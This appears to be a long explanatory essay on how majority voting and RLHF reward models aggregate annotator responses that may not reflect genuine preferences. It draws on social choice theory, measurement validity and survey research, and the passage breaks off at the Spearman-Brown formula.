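# Aggregating responses that may not be preferences: when majority voting and reward modelling can be justified

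## Responses, preferences and what an aggregation rule does with them

Preference aggregation means combining many people's judgements into one collective choice, ranking or score, as in an election. Developers of AI systems also rely on it. They ask people, called annotators, to compare a language model's outputs, fit a scoring function, called a reward model, to the annotators' answers, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

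Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn individual rankings into a collective decision, covers both majority voting and reward modelling. It takes the rankings as given. Survey researchers and psychologists have spent decades studying how people answer questions, and they have found that people often answer without having any ranking to report. A vote count or a reward model combines these answers in the same way as any others. What the result means, and whether anyone has good reason to act on it, depends on what the answers expressed.

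### When a response is not a preference

A response is whatever a person records when asked, such as a vote, a choice between two options, or a rating from 0 to 100. A preference is the person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee. It does not depend on which question the person is asked, or on whether they are asked at all.

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, reasoning that someone who takes one thing when another was available must prefer it. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining human preferences, calls the weakness of this inference the inversion problem. Its example is a smart pantry that records a user eating Doritos whenever they are within reach. The user may well prefer healthier food but eat the Doritos out of habit. Fatigue, distraction and strategic answering can also make people's choices differ from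 their preferences.

In the pantry case a preference at least exists. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where that is doubtful. Several of its examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. Some annotators happened to score the same reply more than once.

A *non-attitude* is a response from someone who has no preference on the matter. People give such answers to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange three times, in which a user says "Hello" and receives a polite offer of help, and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain all three scores.

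A *constructed preference* forms while the person answers, from whatever the question brings to mind. When a user asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, the chatbot declined to take a side, and one annotator scored that reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suppose that the reply looked balanced one time and evasive the other. Both judgements are fair, so the scores give some information about what the annotator cares about, but they do not hold from one occasion to the next.

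A *measurement artifact* comes from the task or the instrument, as when the annotator misreads the scale or does not read the reply. In one PRISM case the chatbot malfunctioned and repeated the user's prompt word for word, and the same annotator scored it 1 and 47. The 1 makes sense, but the 47 probably means that the annotator was not reading.

Some annotators have firm preferences and report them faithfully, but are answering different questions. When asked which of two replies is more "helpful", one looks for information, another for emotional support, and a third for something to act on. Psychometricians call the attribute a question is meant to measure its construct. Measurement invariance holds when the question measures the same construct in the same way across groups, and it fails here. Sometimes the developers themselves mix the questions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan,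 Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points to a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which one part holds judgements of helpfulness and another holds judgements of harmlessness. A reward model fitted to the whole dataset is trained without information about which criterion each answer was based on.

The categories can be hard to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted their cases largely by content, asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable view on the item. By that test, the greeting scores are a non-attitude. But a bored annotator moving the slider arbitrarily could also have produced those three scores, which would make them an artifact. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. A developer might discard a non-attitude, ask again more carefully about a constructed preference, fix the interface that produced an artifact, and rewrite a question that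 people read in different ways.

Two terms from measurement theory help distinguish these failures. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is whether a measurement reflects what it is said to measure, though theorists dispute the exact definition. A bathroom scale that shows 70.1, 70.1 and 70.2 kilograms when the same person steps on it three times in a minute is reliable, and if someone has calibrated it, it is also a valid measure of weight. If a gym used the scale to rank its members by fitness, the readings would be just as reliable, but they would not be a valid measure of fitness. A scale that showed 61, 74 and 68 for the same person would be too unreliable for either purpose.

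The greeting scores resemble the erratic scale, while the annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" resembles the gym's scale. That annotator will give the same answers next month, and repeating the questions won't reveal that other annotators understood the word differently. Repetition can therefore expose a missing or wavering preference, but finding a divergent reading takes other methods, such as comparing how different groups respond to related items or asking people what they took the question to mean.

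### Majority, Borda and Copeland

With two options the obvious rule is majority voting: the option that more people choose wins. Developers also use it to clean up labels. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that taking the most common label from three labelers, in place of a single label, raised agreement with the researchers' own judgements from 72% to 77%. (That is a comparison of responses with other responses; it leaves open what either set measures.)

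With three or more options, a majority can settle each pair, but a further rule has to combine the pairwise results. An option's Borda score is the average rate at which it is chosen over the other options. The Copeland rule counts the pairwise majorities an option wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the two rules disagree. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

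| Colour | Chosen over red | Chosen over blue | Chosen over green | Borda score | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Blue | 3 of 5 | – | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Green | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

Red has the highest Borda score. Blue wins both of its pairwise contests, so it is the Condorcet winner and comes top under Copeland. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find red's win counterintuitive because three people in five put blue first. There is a case for red, though, because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that broadly acceptable options get high Borda scores, and that the standing complaint is that this helps bland options against distinctive ones.

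Borda scores also depend on which options are included. If green, which nobody ranks first, is left out, blue beats red by three to two under every rule. Adding green puts red ahead of blue under Borda, even though everyone still ranks red and blue in the same order as before.

Both rules use only the shares in the table. The table would look the same if the three who chose blue had picked colours at random and happened to agree.

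### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model can produce far more replies than people could compare, so developers need a rule that also covers replies nobody has judged. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while random choices between the two outputs in each pair would produce 50% agreement.

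An annotator's lack of preference can become a tie, a vote or a gap in the data, depending on the answers the interface allows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared clips of agents playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots. They could mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a choice for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude, which has no midpoint, so annotators must favour one response. According to Lambert, almost everyone now reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

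Next comes a formula that links comparisons to scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each option a score r and sets

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other. If we write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the right-hand side becomes σ(r(A) − r(B)).

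The reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a score. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the network scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen reply 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's. The average loss over all comparisons is lowest for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

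In the last step the developers train the language model itself, which in this role they call the policy. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty holds the policy back from drifting too far from its starting point, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how much two probability distributions differ. In the ideal case the outcome has a simple form, which Halpern and colleagues give:

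new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β sets how strongly the score influences training. When β is large, a small difference in score produces a large difference in behaviour.

### Why the fit ranks options by Borda score

The usual statistical account of this procedure is that each reply has some true quality, annotators perceive it with error, and the fit recovers it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions behind that account: every reply has a fixed utility, each annotator compares two utilities after adding a personal bias to each, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. A respondent with no preference does not meet these assumptions. The formula can still be fitted to the data, and we can work out what it computes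 when the assumptions are false.

Suppose there are unlimited comparisons, every pair of options comes up equally often, and each option may take any score at all, with no neural network in between to restrict it. At the best fit, a small change to one option's score cannot lower the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share who chose y over z

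The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, and the left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. (Counting each option's comparison with itself as a tie adds the same amount to both sides and lets the average run over all options.) Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every option and increases with t. Since f(r(y)) equals the Borda score of y, one option has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

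In the colour example, with green's score set to 0, the best fit gives red about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, but only 40% did. The prediction is wrong because one score per colour cannot match all three contests at once, and the best fit matches each colour's average result across its contests.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and credit the theorem in roughly this form to Anderson and colleagues in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF and interpreted it more broadly. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is not available to the reward model, including who answered, which criterion they applied and what noise entered their judgement. The fitted model averages over all of this context by Borda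 score. The theorem assumes only that some share of responses favours each option in a comparison, so it holds for non-attitudes as well as for preferences.

The voting rule changes if the developers first take a majority vote on each pair and then train on the winners. Every share becomes 1 or 0, so an option's average rate of being chosen becomes the fraction of majorities it wins. Ranking by that fraction is the Copeland rule, and in the colour example it now puts blue first. (When every label is 1 or 0, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so no finite best fit exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution and keeps the Borda ordering.) Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments take majority labels first, treating the split behind each majority as noise.

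The loss function matters in the same way. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs losses that reproduce Copeland and another majority-based rule in the limit. It finds that these select the Condorcet winner when there is one, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss systematically fails to. The number of labels per pair matters too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

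Real reward models only approximate any of these rules. Sun and colleagues note that each reply in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison, so most of its score comes from its resemblance to other replies. The Borda theorem describes the optimum of the training objective, not how close a given network comes to it.

### Seventy out of a hundred

The disagreement between Borda and Copeland disappears when there are only two options, and the problem of what the responses mean does not. Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and 70 choose A. Let q be the share of respondents with no preference, and b the chance that one of them answers A. Let p be the share of preference-holders who favour A, and assume that all of these report their preference faithfully. Then

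observed share for A = (1 − q)p + qb

The observed share is 0.7. At least three quite different populations would produce it.

| q | b | p | People who favour A | People who favour B | People with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

In the first population, the count reflects the respondents' preferences. In the second, half the respondents are in effect choosing at random and the rest favour A by nine to one, so the count understates A's lead among people who have a preference. In the third, most people with a preference favour B, but A wins because everyone without a preference chose A, perhaps because it came first on the screen.

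A reversal of this kind requires many one-sided answers from people who have no preference. Even if all of them answer A, more than 40 of the 100 must lack a preference before A's 70 votes can hide a majority for B among the rest. If they split evenly, they shrink A's lead without overturning it, and the argument that random errors cancel in large groups starts from this case.

Polling more people does not help to tell the three populations apart. If 7,000 out of 10,000 choose A, the sampling error shrinks, but there is still one equation with three unknowns. Ghafouri and colleagues make the point about individuals, noting that a single response is compatible with favouring either option or having no preference.

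Like the count, a reward model fitted to these responses gives the same result whichever population produced them. It scores A above the other answer by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If the language model started out equally likely to give either answer, then in the ideal case training with β = 1 would make it answer A 70% of the time, and training with β = 5 would raise that to almost 99%. For the third population, training with β = 5 would therefore produce a model that nearly always gives the answer that most people with a preference would reject.

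Developers can assume values for the unknowns. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however clear the choice. In the terms used here, q = 0.1 and b = 0.5, so an observed 0.70 gives an estimate for p of about 0.72. This correction brings the estimate slightly closer to the true figure for the second population, but moves it further from the true figure of 0.4 for the third.

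Even this model favours the count, because it assumes that p is fixed before people respond. If people construct their preferences as they answer, p may shift with the wording. If they read the question in different ways, p combines answers to several questions. Yet elections produce winners and developers release models, usually without anyone having estimated q or b. Researchers disagree about whether acting on the 70 can be justified without first establishing what the responses measure.

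## The case for establishing validity before aggregating

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that measurement validity is "logically prior to preference aggregation". In their view, it makes little sense to ask how best to combine people's preferences until somebody has checked that the responses are preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues find three assumptions in standard RLHF: each annotator has a preference about the replies, the task captures that preference, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Other critics have mostly attacked the third. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to represent a range of human values, point out that annotators may disagree because they value different things, and propose remedies such as a separate reward model for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that this remedy depends on the first two assumptions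 as much as majority voting does. A personal reward model fitted to the annotator who scored one greeting 10, 50 and 100 would have no preference to learn.

The argument has four steps:

1. A vote count or reward model describes what a group prefers only if the responses behind it describe what the members prefer.
2. People often answer without a preference, or form one from the wording of the question, especially when the question concerns values.
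3. Neither the aggregation rule nor a larger sample reveals when this has happened.
4. Developers therefore need separate evidence about the responses before they can interpret the result as a preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotation tasks are sound, particularly when one reply is clearly better than the other. They question judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where developers rely most on human feedback to learn what people value. They extend the argument to any work that treats human ratings as ground truth, including benchmarks and content moderation.

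### A preference that may be absent

Their formal version allows for annotators who have no preference. For an annotator choosing between A and B, let θ = 1 if the annotator favours A, θ = 0 if they favour B, and θ = ∅ if they have no preference. Let r(c) be the annotator's response under condition c, which covers the timing, wording, order of options and instructions. In the running example, q is the share of respondents with θ = ∅, and p is the share of the others with θ = 1.

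Developers usually observe a person's response r(c) under one condition c and treat it as the person's preference θ. If the person has no preference (θ = ∅), the response is noise. If they have one (θ is 0 or 1) but the condition distorts the answer, the response partly reflects the condition. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that someone with a preference will almost always give the same answer to two versions of the same question, so they propose consistency tests that vary the timing, wording or order.

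Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who has compared two replies and finds them equally good has a ranking, namely a tie, which a developer can use. (The three values of θ leave no room for ties, but a fourth value would fix that.)

Constructed preferences are harder to fit in. Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as a pattern of inconsistency and give them no value of their own. But if people build their preferences partly from the wording, θ changes with c, so there is no fixed θ to compare a response with.

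### Four kinds of response, four treatments

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to handle non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences differently. To see why, suppose that 70 of 100 people chose A, that 20 of those 70 votes look suspicious, and that the other 80 of the 100 votes are sound.

| What the 20 votes were | Recommended treatment | Votes for A after treatment |
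|---|---|---|
| Non-attitudes | Exclude them or give them less weight | 50 of 80, if excluded |
| Constructed preferences | Improve the question and interpret the answers with caution | Between 50 and 70 of 100, depending on the new answers |
| Measurement artifacts | Fix the instrument or screen the annotators | 50 of 100, if the interface had swapped the two buttons |
| Genuine preferences | Train on them, and represent disagreement where it exists | 70 of 100 |

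No single correction gives the right count in every row. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar argument against handling all four with a richer noise model. A non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some, as long as the framing stays the same. They accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be defensible. They object when the answers vary with surface wording or screen position, because a model should not learn to follow either.

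Annotators who understand "helpful" differently can also seem to disagree about values, and a developer might then build personalised models when the problem is the question.

### Choices and prices that disagree

Much of the evidence for constructed preferences goes back to experiments on gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to compare bets in two ways that should have produced the same ranking. Each pair contained a safe bet and a long shot with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

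In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet in each pair they would rather play and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. No money was at stake. If a student's choices and prices express the same ranking, the student should also set a higher price for the chosen bet in each pair.

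The students chose the safe bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time they had chosen the safe bet. When students chose the long shot, they later put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. Indifference probably doesn't explain the reversals, because students who reversed had reported preferences as strong as those of students who did not.

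Aggregating such answers is awkward because the same people's choices and prices favour different bets. If we count each choice as a vote, the safe bets win with 51%. If we count each pair of prices as a vote for the bet with the higher price, the long shots win with 88%.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran a version with real payouts, in which 14 students answered each question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Reversals became less common but persisted. Students priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, and priced the safe bet higher in 11% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot.

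Lichtenstein and Slovic report an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked, the student said they were satisfied with both the prices and the choices. Repeating either question would not have revealed the conflict between the choices and the prices, because the student ranked the bets the same way every time within each method.

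Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people work out their answers. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards to allow for the odds and the possible loss. The adjustment is rough, so the prize has a large effect on the price. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this account, because the size of the prize affected only prices and the size of the possible loss affected only choices.

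### How people build a preference

Economists tried hard to explain the reversals away. In his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including that the experimenters were psychologists. They designed their own experiments to address these, and the reversals persisted.

Slovic concludes that when options are complex or unfamiliar, people work out their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". For example, they might adjust from a starting figure, rely on the most important feature, or ignore whatever the options have in common. How someone asks the question affects which of these methods people use.

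Slovic describes a study by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic in which people compared two highway safety programmes. One saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. A government could therefore find a clear majority for either programme, depending on how it asked.

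Slovic contrasts measuring preferences with weighing. A pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order because each object has a weight that does not depend on the instrument. If preferences were like weights, choosing between two options and pricing them would also give the same order.

However, Slovic reports that reversals disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have helped people discover what they had preferred all along, or it may have trained them to be consistent. Either way, an annotator who scores a reply once gets none of that practice.

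Slovic's practical advice differs from that of Ghafouri and colleagues. He endorses a proposal he made earlier with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, that people who design surveys of environmental values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Such a designer helps respondents form a considered view by taking them through the relevant aspects of the decision one at a time. There is no earlier preference to check the result against, so its merit depends on how well the process was designed. If that is right, the evidence that supports the priority argument also makes it less clear what a valid measurement of preference would be.

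### Rival accounts of validity

Psychologists have disagreed about the meaning of validity for decades, and the priority argument changes with the meaning chosen.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with traits such as anxiety, which have no direct standard of comparison. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To find out whether a test measures proneness to anxiety, a researcher checks many predictions, such as that high scorers will sweat more when they hear that they have failed an exam, that their friends will rate them as tense, and that scores will not depend on social class. The more of these predictions hold, the stronger the case that the test measures anxiety.

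A developer could study annotators' choices in the same way. If the choices measure preferences, they should help predict which assistant people keep using and should not depend on which reply appears first.

Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a measure can improve through use. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, but it later proved so much more regular that they used it to correct touch. Developers might likewise start with pooled responses and improve the measure as they learn more. That would weaken the case for strictly establishing validity first. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say at one point that validity should "precede or accompany" other work on the data.

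*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because heat makes the mercury expand. Correlations between its readings and other measurements are at most evidence that it meets the definition.

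If nobody in a group has a preference, then on this causal definition there is nothing to measure and no group preference to compute, however regular the responses are. If people construct their preferences only when asked, whether their responses are valid measurements depends on what "preference" means. If it means a ranking that exists before the question, the responses are not valid measurements, because there was no such ranking. If it means the ranking a person arrives at while answering, the responses are valid measurements, because that ranking exists and causes them, but it may not last.

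Defining a preference as whatever the choice procedure produces would not avoid the problem, though a defender of aggregation might try it. This is a form of operationalism, which Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, describes as the view that a concept means nothing beyond the operations used to measure it. Under this definition, every response would be valid, but choosing and pricing would measure two different things, and someone would still have to decide which one to act on.

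Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out in *Valid for What?* that the causal definition also leaves open how strong the link between attribute and result must be. If differences in the attribute must be the only cause of differences in results, even the best intelligence test is invalid, because mood and motivation also affect scores. If it is enough for some differences in the attribute to cause some differences in results, too many tests count as valid.

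A vote would meet the weaker condition even if A won only because everyone without a preference picked the first option on the screen, since preferences would still cause some of the differences in the responses. Larroulet Philippi concludes that nobody can judge an instrument's validity without knowing the purpose of the measurement.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, puts purposes at the centre. For Kane, validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of scores, and never to the test or the scores themselves. More ambitious claims need more support. Here are three claims that someone might base on the 70 votes for A:

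- *If we recruit another 100 annotators in the same way and show them the same screen, about 70 will choose A.* This requires a large enough sample and unchanged conditions. It can be true even if half the respondents have no preference.
- *Most people who have a preference prefer A.* This requires evidence about how many respondents had no preference and how they answered.
- *The model should answer A.* This requires, in addition, a reason to give people what they prefer on this question.

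The same count can therefore be valid for predicting annotators' choices but not for measuring their preferences. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that what a score means and whether its use is justified are separate questions that call for different methods, and objects to using one word for both.

### From "not a preference" to "not fit to aggregate"

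Cizek's distinction helps to show a gap in the priority argument between its evidence, which is about what responses mean, and its advice about what developers should do with those responses.

A vote count can reflect people's preferences even when many of the individual responses do not. If half the respondents choose at random and most of the others favour A, A still wins. Ghafouri and colleagues can accept this because their case does not rest on random error alone. They argue that the inconsistent answers in their data lean in one direction.

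Even if the total fails to measure what people prefer, it doesn't follow that nobody should act on it. That conclusion needs the further premise that acting on pooled responses is justified only if they reflect the respondents' preferences, which is not true of responses in general. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, an employer has job applicants manipulate blocks as a test. The employer doesn't care about blocks, but the score may predict something that matters for the job. Jurors vote on whether the defendant committed the crime, and their own wishes are supposed to play no part. Two friends who toss a coin to decide where to eat may have good reason to accept the result, even though they aren't measuring anything.

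Whether the premise applies to a reward model depends on how its developers justify using it. If they say that the model is aligned with human preferences because annotators chose its answers, they have accepted the premise and need evidence that the choices expressed preferences. If they say only that the reward model predicts which answers future annotators will choose, they can test that claim with new annotators, but they would need another reason to train a language model to give those answers.

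## The case that random errors cancel in large groups

Defenders of voting can accept that many individual responses express no preference but still argue that the overall result does. People who answer at random choose A about as often as B, so in a large group their answers roughly balance, and the people who have a preference decide the result. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation.

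Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro developed the argument to defend opinion polls. Surveys had shown that most Americans knew little about politics, and Philip Converse had found in 1964 that many people's answers were unstable. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) argues that public opinion can be solid even if most individual opinions are shaky. Random measurement errors cancel across many respondents, and so do temporary changes of mind, because some people drift towards a policy while others drift away from it. Page and Shapiro expanded the argument in their 1992 book, *The Rational Public*. Converse had published his own version in 1990, and Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), describes the statistical logic of the two as very similar.

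Page and Shapiro supported their argument with data from 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had put to Americans more than once, in identical words, between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion never moved by as much as six percentage points, about the smallest change they could distinguish from sampling error. Opinion also rarely swung back and forth. Of 173 questions repeated often enough to check, only 31 showed significant moves in opposite directions within a few years.

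Could people flipping mental coins produce this stability? Page and Shapiro think not, because coin flips would give an even split every time, whereas real results range from even splits to lopsided majorities. Opinions on related policies also fit together, and they change for understandable reasons. In a recession, for example, fewer Americans want to spend money on the space programme. (Page and Shapiro admit that this coherence is hard to demonstrate quantitatively.)

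### What random answers do to a count

The running model shows when the argument works. Subtracting one half from the observed share gives A's margin over an even split:

observed share for A − 1/2 = (1 − q)(p − 1/2) + q(b − 1/2)

If the people with no preference split evenly, b = 1/2 and the second term is zero. The margin among people with a preference is multiplied by 1 − q, which shrinks it but keeps its sign. In a large enough group, A therefore wins whenever most people with a preference favour A, even if nine respondents in ten have no preference.

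Random responses make a larger sample necessary. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of respondents, so when q = 0.5, which halves the margin, a pollster needs about four times as many people. Suppose 60% of people with a preference favour A. If everyone has a preference, a poll of 100 people puts B ahead about 2% of the time. If half have none, A's expected share drops to 55%, and the poll needs about 400 people to keep the same error rate. If 90% have none, it needs about 10,000.

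"Cancel" is slightly misleading, because the random answers stay in the count and pull it towards an even split. In the example of 70 votes out of 100, if half the respondents chose at random, the preference-holders favoured A by nine to one. The majority vote still picks the right answer, but the percentage understates the preference, and a reward model is fitted to the percentage. It would score A 2.2 points above B if fitted to the preference-holders alone, but only 0.85 points above if fitted to everyone.

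Random answers distort average ratings in the same way. People who click at random on a scale from 1 to 7 average 4, so if half the respondents do this and the rest average 6, the overall mean is 5. Althaus shows that adding errors to people's true scores shifts both the percentages and the means.

### When the errors lean one way

If b differs from one half, the second term of the equation remains however many people answer. A loses, despite being the favourite of most preference-holders, when

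(1 − q)(p − 1/2) + q(b − 1/2) < 0

Suppose p = 0.6, q = 0.4 and b = 0.3, perhaps because option B has a more familiar name, which attracts people who have no view. The preference-holders raise A's share 6 points above an even split, but the others lower it by 8, so A finishes with 48%. A larger sample makes it more likely that the vote will contradict the majority of preference-holders. A still wins about three times in ten with 100 respondents, but almost never with 10,000.

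If many people lack a preference, even a small lean among them can change the result. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, A loses if fewer than 35% of the people with no preference choose it. With q = 0.8, A loses if fewer than 47.5% of them do. A slight bias in the interface can therefore decide the outcome on the questions where a developer would most like to rely on errors cancelling.

Page and Shapiro's findings on stability can't show that b is close to one half. They compared answers to identical questions, so a lean caused by the wording would recur each time and look like settled opinion. Lopsided results rule out purely random answers with even odds, but random answers that favour one option would also produce them. The coherence of opinion across related policies is better evidence, since a quirk of wording in one question would not usually make its results fit those of another. The public's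 response to events is also better evidence, since it suggests that many respondents hold preferences and revise them. Neither finding shows how the remaining respondents lean on a given question.

Page and Shapiro themselves worry about one source of shared error, which is the news. In foreign affairs especially, American officials have misled the whole public at once, as over the Gulf of Tonkin incident that preceded the escalation of the Vietnam War. Page and Shapiro see "grounds for fearing certain kinds of systematic bias" in what people are told. Errors that people pick up from a common source will not cancel. (They also appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem, a separate argument about questions that have a right answer.)

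### When random errors fall unevenly

Even random errors can reverse a majority if they are more common on one side. So far the random answers have come from people with no preference. Suppose instead that all 100 respondents have a preference and 60 prefer A, but half of A's supporters and a tenth of B's misunderstand the question and answer at random. On average, A gets 30 votes from supporters who understood, 15 from supporters who guessed, and 2 from B's supporters who guessed, so B wins by 53 votes to 47.

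Something like this happens in opinion polls, according to Althaus's earlier article, *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*. Poorly informed respondents choose "no opinion" more often, and they answer more randomly when they do answer. Small groups with many well-informed members therefore have more influence on the totals than their numbers warrant. Since well-informed people also tend to be affluent, polls can overstate how common economically conservative opinions are.

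Some defenders of aggregation welcome the extra influence it gives more capable citizens. Althaus (2003), in *The Power of Noise*, quotes Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson, who argued in a 2002 book that in the aggregate "the more politically capable citizens possess dominant influence". The count under-represents less capable citizens if they had preferences and failed to express them, but not if they had none, and we can't tell which from the responses alone.

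A reward model combines many comparisons, so its ranking may also change if coin flips are more common in some pairs than in others. If the same share q of answers in every pair are coin flips, each pairwise share's distance from one half shrinks by the same factor. The Borda scores are averages of those shares, so they shrink towards one half in the same way and the ranking stays the same.

Suppose A is a short reply, and B and C are long replies that are identical except for a small slip near the end of C. People prefer A to either B or C by 60 to 40. Those who read B and C to the end prefer B by 90 to 10. Now suppose 80% of the people comparing B with C stop before the slip and choose at random. B's share against C falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, and the other two comparisons don't change. The fitted scores in the table come from a Bradley-Terry model with C's score set to 0.

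| Reply | Borda score, everyone reads to the end | Fitted score | Borda score, 80% choose at random between B and C | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.65 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

B ranks first if everyone reads carefully, but A replaces it if most people don't, even though the coin flips are fair. The pairwise majorities are the same in both cases: A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C. Even infinitely many annotators would not restore the ranking that careful reading produces.

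Someone who thinks that A should win because it beats both rivals may not mind. But then a better remedy is a rule that chooses A whether or not people read to the end. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model would do that, and Halpern and colleagues report that this is common practice. It requires several independent labels per pair, because with only one annotator the result is as random as that annotator's answer. The cancelling argument therefore supports majority voting on each pair more directly than it supports fitting a reward model to the raw responses.

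### What averaging does to ratings

Psychometricians have their own version of the argument. Suppose several annotators rate the same set of replies for helpfulness, and let ρ be the reliability of a single rating, here the correlation between two annotators' ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

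reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

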